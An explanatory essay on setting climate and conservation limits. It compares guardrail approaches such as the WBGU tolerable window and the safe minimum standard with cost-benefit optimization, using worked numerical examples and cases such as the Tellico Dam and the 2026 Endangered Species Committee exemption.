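# Fixed warming limits versus cost-benefit optimal warming: two ways to set a ceiling on harm

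## The two methods and a small worked example

Climate policy has two methods for deciding how much global warming to accept. In the first, governments choose a level of harm they will not allow, usually a rise in temperature above the pre-industrial level, and then work out what emissions would keep the world below it. In the second, economists add the cost of warming to the cost of preventing it and look for the temperature at which the total is smallest.

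The two methods have given very different answers. In Article 2 of the United Nations climate treaty (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*), governments adopted the aim of preventing "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". The 2015 *Paris Agreement* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2016) put numbers on that aim, committing them to hold warming "well below 2 °C" and pursue efforts to keep it to 1.5°C. *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, by Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues, compares these limits with the work of William Nordhaus, the 2018 Nobel laureate in economics, whose DICE model gave an optimal warming of 3.5°C for 2100.

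### Setting the limit first

A guardrail is an upper limit on harm, or on a proxy for harm such as temperature, that people set before weighing any costs. Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues built a method on guardrails in *The Tolerable Windows Approach*. Many climate studies start with an emissions path and compute the climate that follows. Petschel-Held and colleagues instead started with the set of climates people would tolerate and computed the emissions paths that lead to one of them. The result is an unranked range of permitted paths. The user can then rule out any path that breaks a guardrail on the burden of cutting emissions, such as a minimum energy supply or the highest carbon tax the public would accept.

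Nature sometimes suggests a guardrail, such as the warming at which a large ocean current would break down. More often, Petschel-Held and colleagues accept, politicians have to set it with advice from scientists. Article 2 illustrates the difficulty. It requires change to be slow enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally and for food production to be safe, but it defines neither natural adaptation nor safe food production. Even full knowledge of ecosystems and harvests would not supply these definitions, because they depend partly on what people value.

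A limit also leaves open how to meet it, and economists use cost-effectiveness analysis to compare the options. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives a standard definition in the glossary of its *AR6 WGIII Annex I*. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares the costs of different courses of action that reach the same outcome, which in climate policy is a goal set beforehand. Once that goal is set, the calculation no longer includes the damage from warming.

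### Weighing loss against cost

The same glossary defines cost-benefit analysis as comparing all the good and bad effects of an action after putting a money value on each. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026) lists three things this requires for climate policy: equations that calculate temperature from emissions, a damage function that turns a rise in temperature into a loss to society, and an abatement cost function that gives the price of emitting less than one otherwise would. A computer model that joins an economy to a simple climate in this way is called an integrated assessment model, and DICE is the best known. The cost-benefit optimum is the warming path that leaves people best off after subtracting both climate damage and abatement costs.

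Petschel-Held and colleagues object that a single best path presupposes agreement on the money value of a human life, the sharing of burdens between countries, and the claims of people not yet born. They think it rather unrealistic to expect that agreement in advance. Manski objects to the failure to weigh costs against benefits, and he cites two American reports from 2025. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine described the harm from greenhouse gases but did not discuss the cost of cutting them. Five scientists commissioned by the Department of Energy warned that aggressive cuts could do more harm than good, and they played down the damage from warming. Neither report gives readers a way to choose between a moderate policy and a strict one. Manski is right about that, and the same criticism applies to a temperature limit on its own. But it does not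 answer Petschel-Held and colleagues, since a model can only weigh costs against benefits using weights that somebody has chosen.

### Discounting over a century

The most contentious of those weights concerns time. The bill for abatement arrives early and most of the damage arrives late, so an optimizer needs a rate of exchange between a dollar now and a dollar later. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future gains and losses are worth less in the calculation. Economists usually build it from the Ramsey rule:

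discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, the discount on later people's well-being simply because they come later, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The elasticity η (eta) is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. The product η × g therefore discounts the future because later people will be richer and an extra dollar will be worth less to them.

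Hänsel and colleagues give two sets of values for δ and η. Nordhaus used 1.5 percent and 1.45, and the median answers in a survey of 173 experts were 0.5 percent and 1. Pure time preference (δ) alone makes the well-being of someone living 100 years from now count 77 percent less than that of someone alive today under Nordhaus's value, and 39 percent less under the experts'. With growth at 2 percent a year, the full discount rates are 4.4 percent and 2.5 percent. To prevent a flood that would do a million dollars of damage 100 years from now, it is worth spending about $13,500 today at the higher rate and about $85,000 at the lower one. This sixfold difference comes from δ and η, which no measurement of the climate can supply. The IPCC glossary describes the choice of a rate as a judgement resting on "hidden and/or explicit values".

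Governments still have to choose a discount rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets it at 3.5 percent, the sum of 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 percent for catastrophic and systemic risk, and 2 percent for growth. The rate falls after 30 years and again after 75, because nobody knows the future values of its parts. With these steps, a pound in 100 years is worth about 5 pence today, compared with 3 pence at a constant 3.5 percent. For horizons beyond 50 years, the Treasury also tells appraisers to repeat the calculation without pure time preference, which raises the value to nearly 8 pence.

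Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, reworked the rate at the Treasury's request. They kept pure time preference at 0.5 percent, though they acknowledged that it is zero under some views of welfare and that good estimates are scarce. They lowered growth to 1.5 percent, raised the elasticity to 1.25 and subtracted half a point for the chance of rare economic disasters. This gives 1.875 percent. After looking at bond yields and other evidence, they settled on 2 percent, then added a point for the risk in ordinary projects. They recommended 1.5 percent for projects whose benefits are greatest when society is doing worst, such as preparation for pandemics. On 5 November 2026 the University of York (2026) announced that the government had cut its headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent.

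### A one-variable example

The two methods are easiest to compare on a toy problem. The numbers that follow are inventions for illustration and do not estimate anything. Let T be the warming in degrees Celsius that a planner allows, and suppose that without any controls the world would warm by 3.6°C. Damages and abatement costs, both in percent of economic output, are:

damages = 0.35 × T²

abatement costs = 0.91 × (3.6 − T)²

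Damages grow with the square of warming, so the third degree of warming adds more damage than the second. With no abatement, warming reaches 3.6°C and the abatement cost is zero. Each further tenth of a degree avoided costs more than the last.

An optimizing planner lowers T as long as the next small reduction saves more in damage than it costs in abatement. The saving is 0.70 × T percent of output per degree, and the cost is 1.82 × (3.6 − T). The two are equal at T = 2.6, where damages are 2.37 percent of output, abatement costs are 0.91 percent, and the total loss of 3.28 percent is the smallest possible.

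| Warming | Damages | Abatement costs | Total loss | Total loss if damages triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.79% | 4.01% | 4.80% | 6.38% |
| 1.67°C | 0.98% | 3.39% | 4.37% | 6.32% |
| 2.0°C | 1.40% | 2.33% | 3.73% | 6.53% |
| 2.6°C | 2.37% | 0.91% | 3.28% | 8.01% |
| 3.6°C | 4.54% | 0 | 4.54% | 13.61% |

Now suppose a government sets a guardrail at 2°C. Every temperature up to 2°C is permissible, and the cheapest of them to reach is 2°C itself. The total loss is then 3.73 percent of output, 0.45 percentage points more than at the optimum. An optimizer would call that difference waste, but the government can reply that the damage function is too low. For 2°C to be the best temperature, damages would have to be about 0.73 × T², a little more than double the original. One can therefore translate a limit into a claim about damages, just as one can calculate its shadow price, the gain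 from loosening it by one unit. The government may not believe that claim, however, and may have chosen 2°C for reasons that a percentage of output does not capture.

Suppose next that damages are three times as large. Hänsel and colleagues made a similar change when they replaced a damage function that gave a loss of 2.1 percent of output at 3°C with one that gave 6.7 percent. In the example, the optimum falls to 1.67°C, so the 2°C limit no longer binds a planner who counts damages. A planner who uses only cost-effectiveness analysis would still let warming reach 2°C, because that is the cheapest way to meet the limit, and would lose 6.53 percent of output when a loss of 6.32 percent was possible.

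Guardrails can also contradict one another. Suppose the same government refuses to spend more than 2 percent of output on abatement. With the original numbers, spending 2 percent limits warming to 2.12°C at best, so no policy satisfies both conditions. The IPCC's *Tolerable Windows and Safe Landing Approaches* lists three ways to resolve the conflict: accept more warming, accept more cost, or find cheaper ways to cut emissions. It describes the tolerable windows approach as an extended form of cost-benefit analysis, in which people state how much climate change they will accept and how much they will pay to avoid the rest. A government that adjusts its guardrails until they are compatible is trading warming against money, as in cost-benefit analysis, though it never has to state the rate of exchange.

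### What the example leaves out

The example so far ignores timing. Suppose the world pays for abatement now and the damage falls a century later, on an economy that has grown by 2 percent a year and is about seven times as large. At the experts' discount rate of 2.5 percent, the optimum rises from 2.6°C to 2.9°C. At Nordhaus's 4.4 percent, it rises to nearly 3.5°C, which means almost no abatement. A real model spreads both costs over many decades, so the effect is less crude, but the optimum still moves in the same direction. Manski sums up the general pattern that lower discount rates favour faster and deeper cuts.

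The example also leaves out uncertainty. If the planner thinks the original and tripled damage functions are equally likely to be right, the temperature with the smallest expected loss is 2.03°C. This is below the midpoint between 2.6 and 1.67 because aiming too high does more harm than aiming too low. Choosing 2.6°C when damages are high loses 1.69 percent of output, while choosing 2°C when damages are low loses 0.45 percent. If the tripled function has only a one in ten chance of being right, the best choice rises to 2.46°C. Where nobody can defend any particular odds, Manski favours minimax regret. For each temperature, the planner works out the most it could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight, then picks the temperature where that figure is smallest, which here is 2.08°C. Both rules give results close to 2°C only because of the numbers invented for this example.

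Some economists doubt that adjustments like these are enough. Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, argue that the methodology of integrated assessment models has flawed foundations, and that the flaws matter most where the risks are immense and economies have to change radically. In the example, by contrast, the planner shifts smoothly along two known curves.

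The example also ignores how damage is distributed. At the optimum, the world loses 2.37 percent of its output to climate damage. Everyone could lose 2.37 percent, or a region with a twentieth of world output could lose almost half of its output while the rest of the world loses nothing. The example treats these two cases alike. So do many real models, and Manski concedes that his own earlier work with colleagues did too, by using gross world product as the measure of welfare.

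Finally, both curves are smooth, but the climate may have thresholds. Suppose that once warming passes 2°C, some part of the climate system fails and costs a further 0.5 percent of output. The loss at 2.6°C then rises from 3.28 to 3.78 percent, which is worse than the 3.73 percent at 2°C, so the optimum moves to exactly 2°C, the same ceiling as the government's guardrail. Petschel-Held and colleagues find that a hard limit is formally consistent with maximizing welfare in this special case, where costs rise extremely fast beyond the boundary. But they wrote in 1999 that nobody could yet say reliably where such boundaries lay, so a model that reflected this uncertainty would have to show a risk that rises with temperature instead of a sudden jump in losses at a known temperature.

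## The safe minimum standard and the Tellico Dam

Economists who studied soils, forests and wildlife had already faced the problem of a boundary that nobody can locate. In 1952, forty years before governments signed the climate treaty, the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a rule for it in his book *Resource Conservation*. His "safe minimum standard" requires people to keep a resource out of the "critical zone" from which it cannot recover. In *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, Bishop and Scott trace to him the criticism that cost-benefit analysis is not cautious enough for decisions about the distant future.

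Ciriacy-Wantrup defined the critical zone in economic terms. A resource enters the zone when people have depleted it so much that halting and reversing the damage would cost more than it is worth. A fish stock can reach that point while enough fish remain to breed, if rebuilding the stock would cost more than the fishery could ever earn. Later economists mostly wrote about extinction, which is irreversible at any cost. *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, a working paper from the University of Queensland, criticizes them for neglecting the critical zone and the difference between economic and biological irreversibility.

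Ciriacy-Wantrup regarded the cost of keeping to the standard as an insurance premium against a large and lasting loss. He also thought that planners facing uncertainty can reach a safe minimum more easily than an optimum, and can then move towards the optimum step by step. The tolerable windows approach later followed the same order. But his limit itself depends on a cost calculation, because the critical zone begins where recovery would cost more than it is worth.

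### Bishop's game and its reversal

Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, applied the standard to species and added an exception, so that the rule is to avoid extinction unless the social costs of doing so are unacceptably large. He justified the rule with game theory, treating the decision as a game against nature. The player uses minimax loss, which means choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest.

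Suppose a dam would flood the only valley where a certain plant grows. Giving up the dam costs $10 million. The plant contains the cure for a disease that may or may not break out, and an outbreak without the cure would do $100 million of damage. (These numbers are invented.) The losses, in millions of dollars, are:

| Choice | No outbreak | Outbreak | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dam | 0 | 100 | 100 |
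| Keep the plant | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A minimax player keeps the plant because building could lose 100, while keeping the plant can lose at most 10. The player doesn't need to estimate the chance of an outbreak, which helps when nobody knows it.

Thirteen years later Bishop helped to take this argument apart. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, described a second game, just as plausible, in which the same rule favours extinction. Suppose now that the disease is certain to come and that the uncertainty is about the plant, which may or may not contain a cure:

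| Choice | Plant contains the cure | Plant contains no cure | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dam | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep the plant | 10 | 110 | 110 |

In the worst case, a planner who keeps the plant gives up the dam and still suffers the disease, so the minimax choice is to build the dam. The plant works like insurance in the first game but like a lottery ticket in the second, and a planner who considers only the worst outcome would never buy a lottery ticket. Real species resemble both insurance and lottery tickets. Ready and Bishop concluded that the safe minimum standard is intuitively appealing but that game theory cannot justify it.

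The reversal comes from the minimax rule, since two other rules treat both games alike. A planner who minimizes expected loss keeps the plant in either game if the chance that it will prove useful is above 10 percent. Minimax regret compares each choice with the best one in hindsight, and in both games the largest regret is 10 for keeping the plant and 90 for building the dam. Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, argues that game theory can give the standard a consistent justification after all. The regret calculation partly supports this. It favours keeping the plant as long as that costs less than half of the possible loss, even if the chance of needing the plant is one in a million.

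Ignoring probability in this way was bound to trouble economists who wanted to repair cost-benefit analysis and keep using it. One of them, John Krutilla, led a programme at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, that adapted the valuation of costs and benefits to natural environments and irreversible losses. V. Kerry Smith and Krutilla criticized Bishop's argument in the same journal in 1979. From their point of view, a planner who ignores the odds can pay $9 million, or $90 million, to avoid a loss that will almost certainly never happen. Bishop's escape clause guards against this, but the game does not determine the cost at which the clause should apply. Bishop called setting that limit a matter of distribution between generations, meaning how much people alive now should give up for those who come later.

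### Can a welfare maximizer want a limit?

Later defenders of the standard disagreed over whether it needs a derivation. In the 1990s, Alan Randall and Michael Farmer based it on agreement between people with different moral views. A utilitarian, a believer in duties towards nature and someone who thinks of society as a contract may all accept cost-benefit analysis for everyday decisions. Each also has a reason to suspend it when a resource is about to disappear, and would resume it if conserving the resource required an intolerable sacrifice. Resources' *The Difficulty in Defining Sustainability* similarly describes the standard as a "socially determined demarcation" between moral imperatives and ordinary trade-offs. Tom Crowards, in a 1998 article, emphasised the costs of conservation, which people can usually estimate better than the future value of a species that nobody has studied.

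Margolis and Naevdal (2004), in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, asked when a safe minimum standard is the best policy by ordinary economic criteria. They derived conditions under which a planner should stay at the edge of the risky region, and others under which the planner can dismiss the standard. They found that checking these conditions takes quite limited information about damages and risks.

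A planner can sometimes set a limit without a precise damage estimate. Suppose a fishery is safe as long as the yearly catch stays below a known level, and each tonne above that level earns $1,000 and adds one chance in 10,000 of a collapse. If a collapse would cost $50 million, the extra tonne carries an expected loss of $5,000, so the planner should keep the catch at that level. If a collapse would cost only $5 million, the expected loss is $500 and the planner should allow a larger catch. Any damage figure above $10 million justifies keeping to the safe level, provided that further tonnes are no safer or more profitable than the first.

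This works because the planner knows where the danger starts. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range, the result depends on how wide the range is. Suppose a collapse costs $200 million and each step back from the danger costs $5 million. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of ten steps, stepping back once removes a tenth of the risk, which is worth $20 million. With a hundred possible steps, it removes only a hundredth, worth $2 million, so the planner will not pay for it. The economist Diekert cites Mitra and Roy (2006), who showed that an unknown threshold can lead a planner to adopt a safe minimum standard, and Brozović and Schlenker (2011), who showed that it can also lead to less precaution. More uncertainty therefore does not always strengthen the case for a limit.

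Nævdal (2013), in *Safe Minimum Standard (SMS)*, defines the standard as a rule for choosing only among actions that carry no risk of catastrophe, so applying it also requires people to tell which actions carry that risk. A wildlife agency can often do this. But the planet has already warmed, and every available emissions path may carry some risk of catastrophe. In that case the rule excludes all of them unless someone first decides how small a risk can be treated as zero.

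### The snail darter

The United States put a limit of this kind into law with Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which requires federal agencies to ensure that their projects are not likely to jeopardize the survival of a listed species. As Congress first wrote it, the section had no exception for cost.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, started building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In August 1973 David Etnier, a zoologist, found the snail darter there, a small fish then thought to live nowhere else. The government listed it as endangered in 1975, and opponents of the dam went to court. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the dam was nearly finished and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it.

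In *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Court ruled for the snail darter by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had intended to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". He accepted that some people would think the wasted millions mattered far more than the fish, but held that the Act gave courts no authority to make "such fine utilitarian calculations". The Court thus treated the Act as a pure guardrail that barred judges from weighing the fish against the dam, and it ruled without deciding which was worth more.

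Congress responded within months by creating the Endangered Species Committee, which could exempt projects from the law. It was soon nicknamed the "God Squad" because it could permit an extinction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the members are six senior federal officials and one person from each affected state. To grant an exemption, they must find that the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it is of regional or national significance. The applicant must also have followed the rules in good faith. These tests are more definite than Bishop's "unacceptably large". They also differ from an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the committee compares the project with its alternatives and does not have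 to put a price on the species.

The Endangered Species Committee took up Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused an exemption. Its staff had estimated the benefits of completing the project at roughly $6.5 million a year and the remaining costs, including the value of the farmland that the reservoir would flood, at roughly $7.2 million. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser and a member of the committee, remarked that the dam was about 95 percent complete and still not worth finishing. The staff's estimate left out the money already spent because nobody could recover it.

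The legal limit and the cost-benefit review both gave grounds for stopping the dam, but it went ahead. Later in 1979, the project's supporters in Congress added a clause to a spending bill to exempt Tellico from the Act. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill in September, and the reservoir began to fill in November. No one had shown that the cost of obeying the law was unacceptable, and the only official body responsible for deciding the question had found that it was acceptable. Congress could overrule that body because it had created the legal limit itself.

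The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers and later found further populations, and the government took it off the endangered list in 2022. In 2025 the biologist Thomas Near and colleagues argued that it was never a separate species, only an eastern population of the stargazing darter. This history shows how much a hard limit can depend on uncertain facts. The Court's ruling was absolute, but it was triggered by the finding that the dam would wipe out a species, a judgement biologists had made from incomplete surveys. The later discoveries do not vindicate Congress's 1979 decision, because Congress did not know about them at the time.

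### The exemption of 2026

The committee granted one exemption in 1979, for a dam in Wyoming, and another in 1992, for timber sales in Oregon. It granted no more until 31 March 2026, when it exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. E&E News' *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* reported that the committee had never considered an exemption so broad. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, and a lease is projected to last 40 years.

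The species most at risk is the Rice's whale, of which the National Marine Fisheries Service estimated in 2022 that 51 were left. In 2025 the service found that drilling could jeopardize the whale's survival without precautions, such as measures to stop ships from striking it. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies were already working under reasonable and prudent alternatives of this kind. The ordinary tests for an exemption require that no such alternative exists, so an exemption would have been hard to justify under them.

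The committee did not apply them. It relied on another part of the Act, which says the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the secretary of defense finds one necessary for national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made that finding on 13 March. The members concluded in their order, reprinted in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), that such a finding removes both the application process and the standards for judging an application. They voted unanimously, and according to E&E News they said they had no discretion to vote otherwise.

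Hegseth acknowledged that whale protections were not halting oil production at the time, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*. He argued that environmental groups might persuade a court to strike down the government's wildlife analysis, which would stop production, harm the armed forces and help the country's adversaries. The justification for the exemption was thus the risk of a future court ruling. The committee also ordered the existing precautions to continue, but the Harvard program considers it unclear how anyone could enforce them under the Act once the activities are exempt from it.

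Environmental groups challenged the exemption in three lawsuits. In its *Amended Complaint* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity disputes that a defense secretary can waive the Act's requirements by invoking the words "national security". *Challenging Hegseth’s National Security Gambit*, a legal commentary, warns that if the government's reading is right, nothing limits the exemptions it can grant itself. In May the Justice Department argued that the Center had sued in the wrong court because only appeals courts may review the committee's decisions (Bloomberg Law, *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues*, 2026). In June a federal judge dismissed a separate challenge to the 2025 wildlife analysis, ruling that the exemption had made that case moot (Farah, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, 2026).

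Under the Act, the power to call a cost unacceptable has belonged to a committee with written tests, to Congress, and to a single cabinet member who does not have to publish a comparison of costs. The Trump administration has proposed four changes to the rules under the Act. National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026) explains that these would make it easier for officials to consider economic costs in decisions about protecting wildlife. Cost could then affect whether the limit protects a species in the first place, before any committee considers an exemption.

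## The German council's window of 1995

In 1995 the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU, its German initials) tried to set a limit on harm for the climate as a whole, whereas the Endangered Species Act sets one for each species. The council, made up of natural and social scientists, advises the German government. It was writing for the first conference of the climate treaty's member countries, held in Berlin that spring.

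WBGU's *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995) worked backwards from harm to emissions. It started with the strain that nature and society could bear, then derived the tolerable climates, from those the carbon dioxide concentrations, and finally the emissions. It left largely open how emissions would be divided among countries. Petschel-Held and colleagues, one of whom had worked out this inverse method for the council, published the mathematics four years later.

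### From two principles to a window

The council started from two principles, the "preservation of Creation" and the prevention of excessive costs. It did not try to measure them on a common scale, so a gain on one could not make up for a loss on the other.

To apply the first principle properly, the council would have needed a model of the ecological damage each climate causes and an accepted way to measure it. Neither existed, so it used global mean temperature as a rough substitute. Today's ecosystems took shape during the Quaternary, the geological period of the ice ages. The global mean was about 10.4°C in the last ice age and 16.1°C in the Eemian, the warm period before it. The council expected drastic changes in ecosystems outside this range. It extended the range by half a degree at each end, which put the ceiling at 16.6°C. The pre-industrial temperature was 14.6°C, so the ceiling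 allowed 2°C of warming, of which 0.7°C had already happened.

Without the half degree, the ceiling would have been 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level. The council said only that it had set all its limits generously, to avoid overstating the cuts that climate policy would have to make. It gave no ecological reason for the half degree.

The second principle concerns the cost of climate change itself, although its wording might suggest the cost of cutting emissions. The council cited economists who thought losses of 3 to 5 percent of world output a year would seriously disrupt society, and it took 5 percent as the most the world could bear. For comparison, it noted that West Germany was transferring about 5 percent of national output to the former East each year. Petschel-Held and colleagues add that these transfers had brought the country close to the limit of what it could afford.

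The council then had to decide how fast the world could warm before losses reached 5 percent. Most studies estimated that if carbon dioxide doubled over the following century, the yearly cost would be 1 to 2 percent of world output. In the council's models, such a doubling meant warming of about 0.2°C per decade. But these studies left out droughts, floods and storms, and interactions with other problems such as soil degradation. The council judged that with these included, warming of 0.2°C per decade could cost as much as 5 percent. Petschel-Held and colleagues estimated this cost at 4 to 5 percent.

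The council called its assumptions about damage an "educated guess", and the limit is sensitive to them. It assumed that losses grow with the square of the rate of warming, so if warming of 0.2°C per decade costs 2 percent of output instead of 5, losses reach 5 percent only at about 0.32°C per decade. A guardrail built this way therefore needs a damage estimate, as cost-benefit analysis does, but only of the point at which damage becomes unbearable. The council also had an argument that did not rely on monetary losses. Ecosystems probably struggle to adapt to more than 0.1°C per decade, and even if they are twice as adaptable as experts usually assumed, the limit is 0.2°C per decade.

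Finally, the council assumed that adaptation becomes harder near the ceiling, much as a fever becomes more dangerous the higher it rises. With T as the global mean temperature and the rate in degrees per decade, its damage function for a warming world is:

up to 15.6°C: loss = 5% × (rate / 0.2)²

from 15.6°C to 16.6°C: loss = 5% × (rate / 0.2)² / (16.6 − T)

Setting the loss at 5 percent and solving for the rate gives the speed limit at each temperature:

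| Global mean temperature | Warming since pre-industrial times | Fastest permitted warming per decade |
|---|---|---|
| up to 15.6°C | up to 1.0°C | 0.20°C |
| 16.1°C | 1.5°C | 0.14°C |
| 16.35°C | 1.75°C | 0.10°C |
| 16.5°C | 1.9°C | 0.06°C |
| 16.6°C | 2.0°C | 0 |

On a graph of temperature against its rate of change, these limits enclose an area called the tolerable window, and a climate is acceptable as long as it stays inside. In the damage function, losses depend on the speed of warming, so a planet that had stopped warming at 1.9°C would have none. Only the temperature ceiling guards against the lasting harm of a hotter world.

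### Working back to emissions

Petschel-Held and colleagues describe the climate with three quantities besides yearly emissions, E. F is all the carbon that people have emitted so far, in billions of tonnes (GtC), C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), and T is again the temperature. With their parameter values, the model is:

yearly change in F = E

yearly change in C = 0.00151 × F + 0.47 × E − 0.0215 × (C − 290)

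yearly change in T = 0.087 × ln(C / 290) − 0.017 × (T − 14.6)

The first equation keeps a running total of emissions. In the second, each billion tonnes of carbon adds 0.47 ppm to the air. The ocean gradually absorbs about 85 percent of it, and the rest stays in the air. In the third, extra carbon dioxide speeds up warming, and past warming slows it. To run the model backwards, one picks a temperature path, uses the third equation to find the concentration that would produce it, and then uses the second to find the emissions.

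The long-run total is the easiest result to check. If the temperature settles at 16.6°C, all three changes are zero. The third equation then gives a concentration of 429 ppm, and the second gives total emissions of 1,975 GtC. People had already emitted 426 GtC by 1995, which leaves about 1,550 GtC. Once they have emitted that much, emissions have to be zero. Fossil fuel resources contained roughly 3,500 GtC, so emissions would reach the limit long before the fuel ran out. Without the extra half degree, the ceiling would be 16.1°C and the remaining total would fall to about 980 GtC, a cut of more than a third.

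At the 1995 rate of 7.9 GtC a year, 1,550 GtC would last almost two centuries, but the speed limit requires spreading the emissions over a much longer period. Petschel-Held and colleagues used control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, to find the most that people could emit by any given date. The solution is to emit as much as possible until the climate reaches the edge of the window and then to follow the edge.

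Taken literally, this produces a bizarre path. The world was warming by about 0.07°C per decade in 1995. To reach 0.2°C per decade immediately, the CO2 concentration would have to jump from 360 to about 419 ppm, which takes 125 GtC, or sixteen years of emissions at once. Yearly emissions could then rise slowly to 8.5 GtC in 2010. After fifteen years at the maximum warming rate, the temperature would reach 15.6°C, where the limit on that rate begins to tighten, and emissions would have to fall by a quarter within a year. The last degree of warming would take a hundred years, twice as long as at the maximum rate. The concentration would peak at 460 ppm, well above its final level, because temperature responds slowly and the ocean keeps absorbing carbon. A fixed limit on concentration would therefore rule out paths that a temperature limit permits.

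No government could follow such a path, and Petschel-Held and colleagues do not suggest trying. They write that anyone who dislikes the solution has to change the assumptions, which is not a job for science alone. The council had changed them by considering only smooth paths. On its preferred path, emissions start to turn downward in 2000, fall by 0.91 percent a year from 2003 until 2155, and fall by 0.25 percent a year after that.

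| Emissions from 1995 until | Theoretical maximum | Smooth path |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 475 GtC | 370 GtC |
| 2100 | 640 GtC | 585 GtC |
| 2195 | 865 GtC | 800 GtC |
| the long run | 1,550 GtC | 1,550 GtC |

The council compared this smooth path with a policy of waiting. Emissions could keep growing as before for about 25 years, but they would then have to fall by some 40 percent within a few years. Waiting would allow only 2 percent more carbon emissions over two centuries, 820 GtC instead of 802 GtC. WBGU's English summary, *Scenario for the derivation of global CO2-reduction targets and implementation strategies* (1995), describes technologies capable of such a sudden cut as "not even remotely conceivable". Both paths stay inside the window, so the council had to choose between them on other grounds. It chose the smooth path because countries could carry it out and plan for it.

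### Emissions corridors

A single emissions path does not show how much choice remains, so Petschel-Held and colleagues computed the highest and lowest emissions that any permitted path could have in each future year. The band between these two levels is called an emissions corridor. The researchers also assumed that emissions could not rise or fall by more than 2 percent a year. This added a limit on the pace of cuts, which the council's original window lacked.

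An emissions path must stay inside the corridor to be permitted, but staying inside is not enough. The upper edge stands at about 6.1 GtC in 2200, but the world can emit that much in 2200 only if it first follows the lower edge for more than a century, cutting emissions by 2 percent every year until 2105, and then lets them grow by 2 percent a year. A world that tried to follow the upper edge all the way would leave the window.

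Petschel-Held and colleagues tested a simple family of paths to sort good ones from bad. In each, emissions grow by 2 percent a year, shift from growth to decline, and then fall at a constant rate. They found that the world could wait at most fifteen years, after which it would have to cut emissions by the full 2 percent a year for a long time. If it started at once, it could take up to thirty years to shift from growth to decline. The gentlest possible cuts would require starting at once and reducing emissions by at least 0.7 percent a year.

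The calculation doesn't rank the paths or estimate their costs, so a government still needs some other reason to choose one, such as cost, fairness or ease of planning. The IPCC describes a corridor as the "room to manoeuvre" for climate policy, and measured how delay would shrink it. It used the council's limits, a climate model with more gases and a maximum emissions cut of 4 percent a year. If emissions followed their expected course until 2010, the corridor became much narrower. When the IPCC also let developing countries postpone their cuts until their emissions per person matched those of rich countries, what remained for the rich countries looked like "a straightjacket rather than an emission corridor with ample choice". This method measures the effect of delay by the options lost, without having to express it in money.

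### Good enough instead of best

Petschel-Held and colleagues acknowledged how much of the window rests on judgement. They wrote that different decision-makers may want different windows and that all their numbers are provisional. They also conceded that the approach conflicts with maximizing welfare. Maximizing welfare justifies a hard limit only if damages rise sharply at the boundary. Otherwise it would allow 2.01°C of warming if the saving were large enough, which a guardrail forbids however large the saving.

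Their defence draws on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "bounded rationality". Simon argued that people rarely have the information or time to find the best option, so they decide what would be good enough and take an option that meets that standard. He called this satisficing. For example, a family may insist on three bedrooms and a commute of under half an hour, then buy a house that offers both without working out how many minutes of travel a bedroom is worth.

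Petschel-Held and colleagues think environmental politics usually works this way. Governments agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals and limit sulphur dioxide on the strength of largely qualitative science, without first weighing the cost of cuts against the damage in detail. This description is accurate, but it doesn't show that governments chose good limits. A stronger argument is that people can agree on a limit for different reasons. Two governments that would never agree on the monetary value of a species may both reject 4°C of warming.

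Satisficing helps less when no option is good enough. A family that cannot find a suitable house has to give up the third bedroom or accept a longer journey, and governments whose guardrails conflict face the same kind of trade-off. Petschel-Held and colleagues accept this and don't offer the window as a complete replacement for cost-benefit analysis. They expect negotiators to revisit the limits or even to agree on a measure of welfare later. They also describe a compromise that replaces the window's sharp boundary with damage that rises steeply but smoothly around the limit, so that ordinary optimization methods can be used.

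### Can anyone promise to stay inside?

Hadi Dowlatabadi, who works with integrated assessment models, objected that natural variation alone might breach the limits. The council's limit on the rate of warming amounts to 0.02°C a year, and the global temperature can naturally change by more than that from one year to the next. Petschel-Held and colleagues replied that guardrails should apply to quantities that vary little, or else include a probability. They cited Dutch law, which entitles citizens to protection from a once-in-a-century flood, but hardly from one "of biblical dimensions".

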